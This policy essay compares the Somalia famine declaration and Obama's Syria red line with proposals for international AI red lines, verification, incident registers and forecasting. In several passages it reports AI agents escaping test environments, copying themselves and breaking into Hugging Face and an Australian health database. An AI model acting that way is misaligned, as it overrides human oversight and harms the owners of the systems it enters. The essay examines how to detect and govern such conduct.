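Two monitoring groups, one run by the UN's food agency and one funded by the US government, began warning in August 2010 that failed rains would bring a food crisis to Somalia. They issued dozens of bulletins over the next eleven months, but donors responded slowly. On 20 July 2011 the UN declared a famine in two southern regions, and donors quickly gave much more. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis had killed about 258,000 people by April 2012, around half of them children under five.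 About half of the victims had died before the declaration.

The word "famine" achieved what months of bulletins had not, although the hunger had worsened by degrees. This supports the idea that an alarm works largely by convention. But the definition of famine includes a death rate, so the alarm could not sound until two people per 10,000 were dying each day, roughly four times the normal rate. In a region of a million people, that is 200 deaths a day, or about 6,000 a month.

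An earlier declaration would not have saved everyone, because the Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had expelled many aid agencies, and US counter-terrorism rules made donors wary of sending aid there. When severe drought returned in 2017, donors acted on the forecasts much sooner, and the UN never had to declare a famine. Aid agencies also had better access by then, but the response suggests that people can learn to treat an earlier signal as the alarm.

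### A line crossed in Syria

In August 2012 President Barack Obama told a reporter that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used in Syria's civil war would be a red line and would change his calculus. He did not say what he would do. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that Syrian government forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more support for the rebels.

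On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died, but other estimates were much lower. UN inspectors were already in Damascus but took five days to reach the site, and their mandate let them report whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them, which it seemed unlikely to do. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria agreed. By late June 2014 the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

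Critics say that Obama failed to enforce his own line and taught other governments that American threats were empty. His defenders reply that the threat of force got Syria to surrender far more chemical weapons than bombing could have destroyed. Critics answer that Syria had not given up everything, since its air force killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Both sides have a point, because the line did not deter the attack on Ghouta, but the threat that followed made the disarmament possible.

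The original line was badly drawn because the phrase "a whole bunch" let the Syrian government test it with small attacks. The line that replaced it in the September 2013 agreement was better because it banned possession as well as use, and inspectors can find and count stocks of chemical weapons before anyone fires them. But the inspectors depended heavily on Syria's own declaration of what it had.

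### What a working red line needs

The line needs a definition that outsiders can check, such as a death rate, rather than a vague amount like Obama's "a whole bunch". Someone independent must have enough access to apply it, which the inspectors in Damascus did not have for five days. The parties must also specify a response, since the famine scale did not oblige anyone to send money and Obama had not committed to a particular action. Finally, the line must be far enough from the harm to leave time for people to notice the crossing, agree that it has happened and act, even if a model reaches it earlier than past trends suggest.

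A red line that lacks any one of these will probably fail. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding when needed, all four would hold only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

### Capabilities, behaviours and uses

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. The campaign distinguishes limits on how AI systems behave from limits on how people use them. Some of its examples of behaviour are capabilities. These are worth treating separately because a model can have a skill for months before anyone sees it used.

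A red line on a capability might forbid companies from releasing a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. This kind of line would give the most warning, because a model gains the ability before it causes harm. AISI's simulated attacks are a start towards defining that ability, but models have already mastered some of them, and a model may fail only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. The observer would need access to unreleased models. The natural response to a crossing would be to hold back the model until the operators of important networks had fixed the flaws it could find.

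A red line on behaviour might be that no AI system may copy itself to outside computers without permission. Investigators can check this more easily, because they only have to establish whether a copy is running on someone else's server. METR and Redwood Research reconstructed much of the July hack from OpenAI's records, so outsiders can do such work if a company gives them access. The margin is small, because the copy may have made others by the time anyone finds it. Negotiators could widen the margin by drawing the line at any escape from a test environment, which OpenAI's agents managed weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

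Governments already have one red line on how AI is used. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can check whether they comply, since neither country will open its nuclear command systems to inspectors. Giving an officer two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might also satisfy the wording, even though the officer would have little control. Both countries may keep to the agreement anyway, because neither president gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The agreement is therefore a poor model for red lines that a company or government could gain by crossing.

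### What scientists and companies agreed in 2024

In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement proposing five red lines. The red lines covered systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or deceive their makers. Much of the wording was vague. For example, an AI system was not to increase its power "unduly", which leaves unclear how large an increase would cross the line.

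The red line on cyberattacks was clearer. It ruled out systems that could, on their own, carry out attacks causing serious financial losses. Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack on a whole company network in 2026, had arguably crossed it. But the signatories were individual scientists, so no government or company had promised to treat crossing the line as a breach.

Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could decide what counted as severe, adequate or intolerable. Most of the leading companies published thresholds, then revised them as their models improved. Governments at the summit agreed to work towards shared thresholds, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none.

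### The end-of-2026 deadline

More than 300 prominent people have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, among them 11 former heads of state and ministers and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure the lines were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers themselves envisaged only that, by then, the UN General Assembly might take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states might start treaty talks.

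The campaign does not endorse particular lines, and its examples still need a lot of work. One would ban AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It is unclear whether this bans the ability or only the unauthorised act. A model that can copy itself when told to can probably also do so without being told. "Significantly improving" is also hard to apply now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

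The organisers held six workshops in five countries, and participants at every workshop raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is encouraging, but it is much easier to agree on a list of dangers than on the point at which each becomes intolerable.

In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named red lines as one of four priorities, according to IISD, a policy institute. The official summary had different main themes, including unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports. The next meeting is in May 2027.

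The subject became more prominent in September. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*) and independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of 194 General Assembly speeches mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. It also describes the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI. On the day of that meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

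The United States opposed any international control of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue drift towards global governance. The July hack had not changed the American position, since Kratsios had told the Council much the same a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States and China had both signed G20 principles that discourage new AI-specific laws, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

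Yet on 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had also discussed warning each other early of threats, and that the next round of talks was due by November. Earlier that week the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

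By early December governments had not agreed on any general red lines, and the campaign's deadline was less than a month away. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for advanced AI and common ways of checking its risks. He wanted countries to develop a framework for managing the risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if they do, it may arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

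### Will governments let anyone check?

A government that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to respect a red line itself. The campaign's organisers answer that states have accepted inspection before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is a poor precedent because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. AI poses a similar problem to biological weapons, since anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and hide the copies. But training a leading model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide.

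It is also unclear who would do the checking. Neither the United States nor China has an institution with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In June 2026 the United States began building a classified process for testing models' hacking skills, but it is voluntary and several agencies want to lead it. The two governments can hardly agree that a model has crossed a red line if neither has decided who should make that judgment.

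MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, therefore recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on shared problems such as hacking and unreliable systems, rather than anything like an arms-control treaty. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise thinks in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Limited cooperation of this kind seems a more realistic place to start than a treaty. A government that notifies a rival of a runaway agent reveals far less than one that admits inspectors, and it has a reason to notify the rival if the agent might reach the rival's networks and be mistaken for a deliberate attack.

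### Would a line do more harm than good?

Developers might treat a red line as permission to go right up to it. This is dangerous because nobody can measure capabilities exactly. Suppose ten developers each stop when their tests put a model 5 per cent below the line, and the tests have a standard error equal to 10 per cent of the line. Each model then has about a 31 per cent chance of being over the line. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is over is more than 97 per cent. If they all stop 20 per cent below, that chance falls to about 21 per cent. A ban therefore needs a buffer zone below the line, where developers must tell the regulator and add safeguards. They will still race up to the edge of the buffer, but that does less harm.

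A line in the wrong place can also reassure people falsely. Hurlstone's players were content with the middle of the range, and people can starve in a district that falls just short of the definition of famine. The famine scale partly deals with this with an "emergency" level just below famine, and negotiators on AI could also use several levels. A line based on the hacking tests of 2024 would have been useless by 2026, so negotiators could also set a date on which each line lapses unless experts confirm it.

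Finally, capabilities usually grow in small steps, so no single model may seem different enough from the last to justify an alarm. But legal limits often divide a smooth scale. A driver just over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, yet the limit works because the police can measure a driver's alcohol level and everyone knows the penalty. The comparison is weaker for AI because measurement is poor, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed.

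Capabilities also spread from one developer to the next. Once a model that anyone can download has crossed a red line, nobody can recall it. The alarm therefore has to sound when the first closed model crosses the line. Part of the response should be to prepare for other models to cross it too, for instance by fixing the software flaws that such models can find.

### Indices with a named response

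Indicators avoid some of these problems because nobody has to agree on a prohibition. Epoch AI's index of hacking tests and METR's time horizons are public and already show roughly how fast capabilities are growing. But their makers have to keep adding harder tasks, and the published figures may miss models that companies keep for internal use. Relying on indicators alone is also risky, because donors waited for the declaration in Somalia even though the bulletins were public and largely correct.

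In British monetary policy, a simple rule connects an indicator to a response. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 per cent target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank intends to do. The national statistics office measures inflation, so the Bank cannot avoid the letter by choosing a more favourable figure. Writing a letter also takes little effort, so nobody has much reason to resist the rule.

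A government could do the same for AI. It might require its technology minister to respond in a public letter within two weeks whenever an independent institute found that models from two companies had passed a stated level of hacking ability. The minister could still decide to do nothing, but would have to say so and explain why. Other governments would see the letter at the same time as the companies and the public. That would provide some of the common knowledge an alarm needs without requiring anyone to agree beforehand on a ban.

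### Registers of incidents

An incident register records what AI systems have done outside tests, so people can't dismiss its contents as contrived. METR's collection of 44 cases is a small example. California's reports are confidential, which may make companies more candid but keeps the reports from creating common knowledge. American aviation has combined candour with publicity since 1976. Pilots report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce the rules. They usually escape a penalty if the error was unintentional. NASA removes their names and publishes what others can learn. AI companies could report escapes from test environments on similar terms, and an outside body could publish the monthly count.

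Raw incident counts can mislead. If reported incidents triple in a year while people use AI agents six times as much, the rate of reported incidents per use has halved, although total harm may have tripled. Counts can also rise because companies have started looking for incidents, as Anthropic did after the July hack. A register should therefore include how much AI agents are used and how companies search for incidents. Otherwise the company that searches most carefully will seem the most dangerous, and others will learn to search less.

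### Forecasts that name what would change a mind

Even a good indicator won't settle an argument if people have not said what they expect it to show. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

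The exercise barely changed anyone's view. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow their twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. People this far apart about the end of the century seem to disagree about much more than the next few years of AI.

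Such forecasts are still useful because they expose inconsistent reasoning. A person's estimate today should equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E happens) + P(not E) × P(H if E does not happen)

where H is the danger and E the event. Suppose a worried person puts the danger at 20 per cent, thinks the event has an even chance of happening by 2030, and would then raise the estimate to 25 per cent. If 2030 passes without it, they must lower the estimate to 15 per cent. Now take a sceptic who starts at 0.12 per cent, gives the event a 10 per cent chance and would then move to 1 per cent. If it doesn't happen, the sceptic should go down to about 0.02 per cent. Someone who would become more worried if the event happened, but no less worried if it didn't, has made a mistake.

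People can also agree on a response without agreeing about extinction. In the same study, the two groups were much closer on the chance that AI would do humanity a broader kind of severe harm within a thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40. A minister and a company director who disagree about extinction could still both write down, before the next model appears, which hacking result would make them support a delay.
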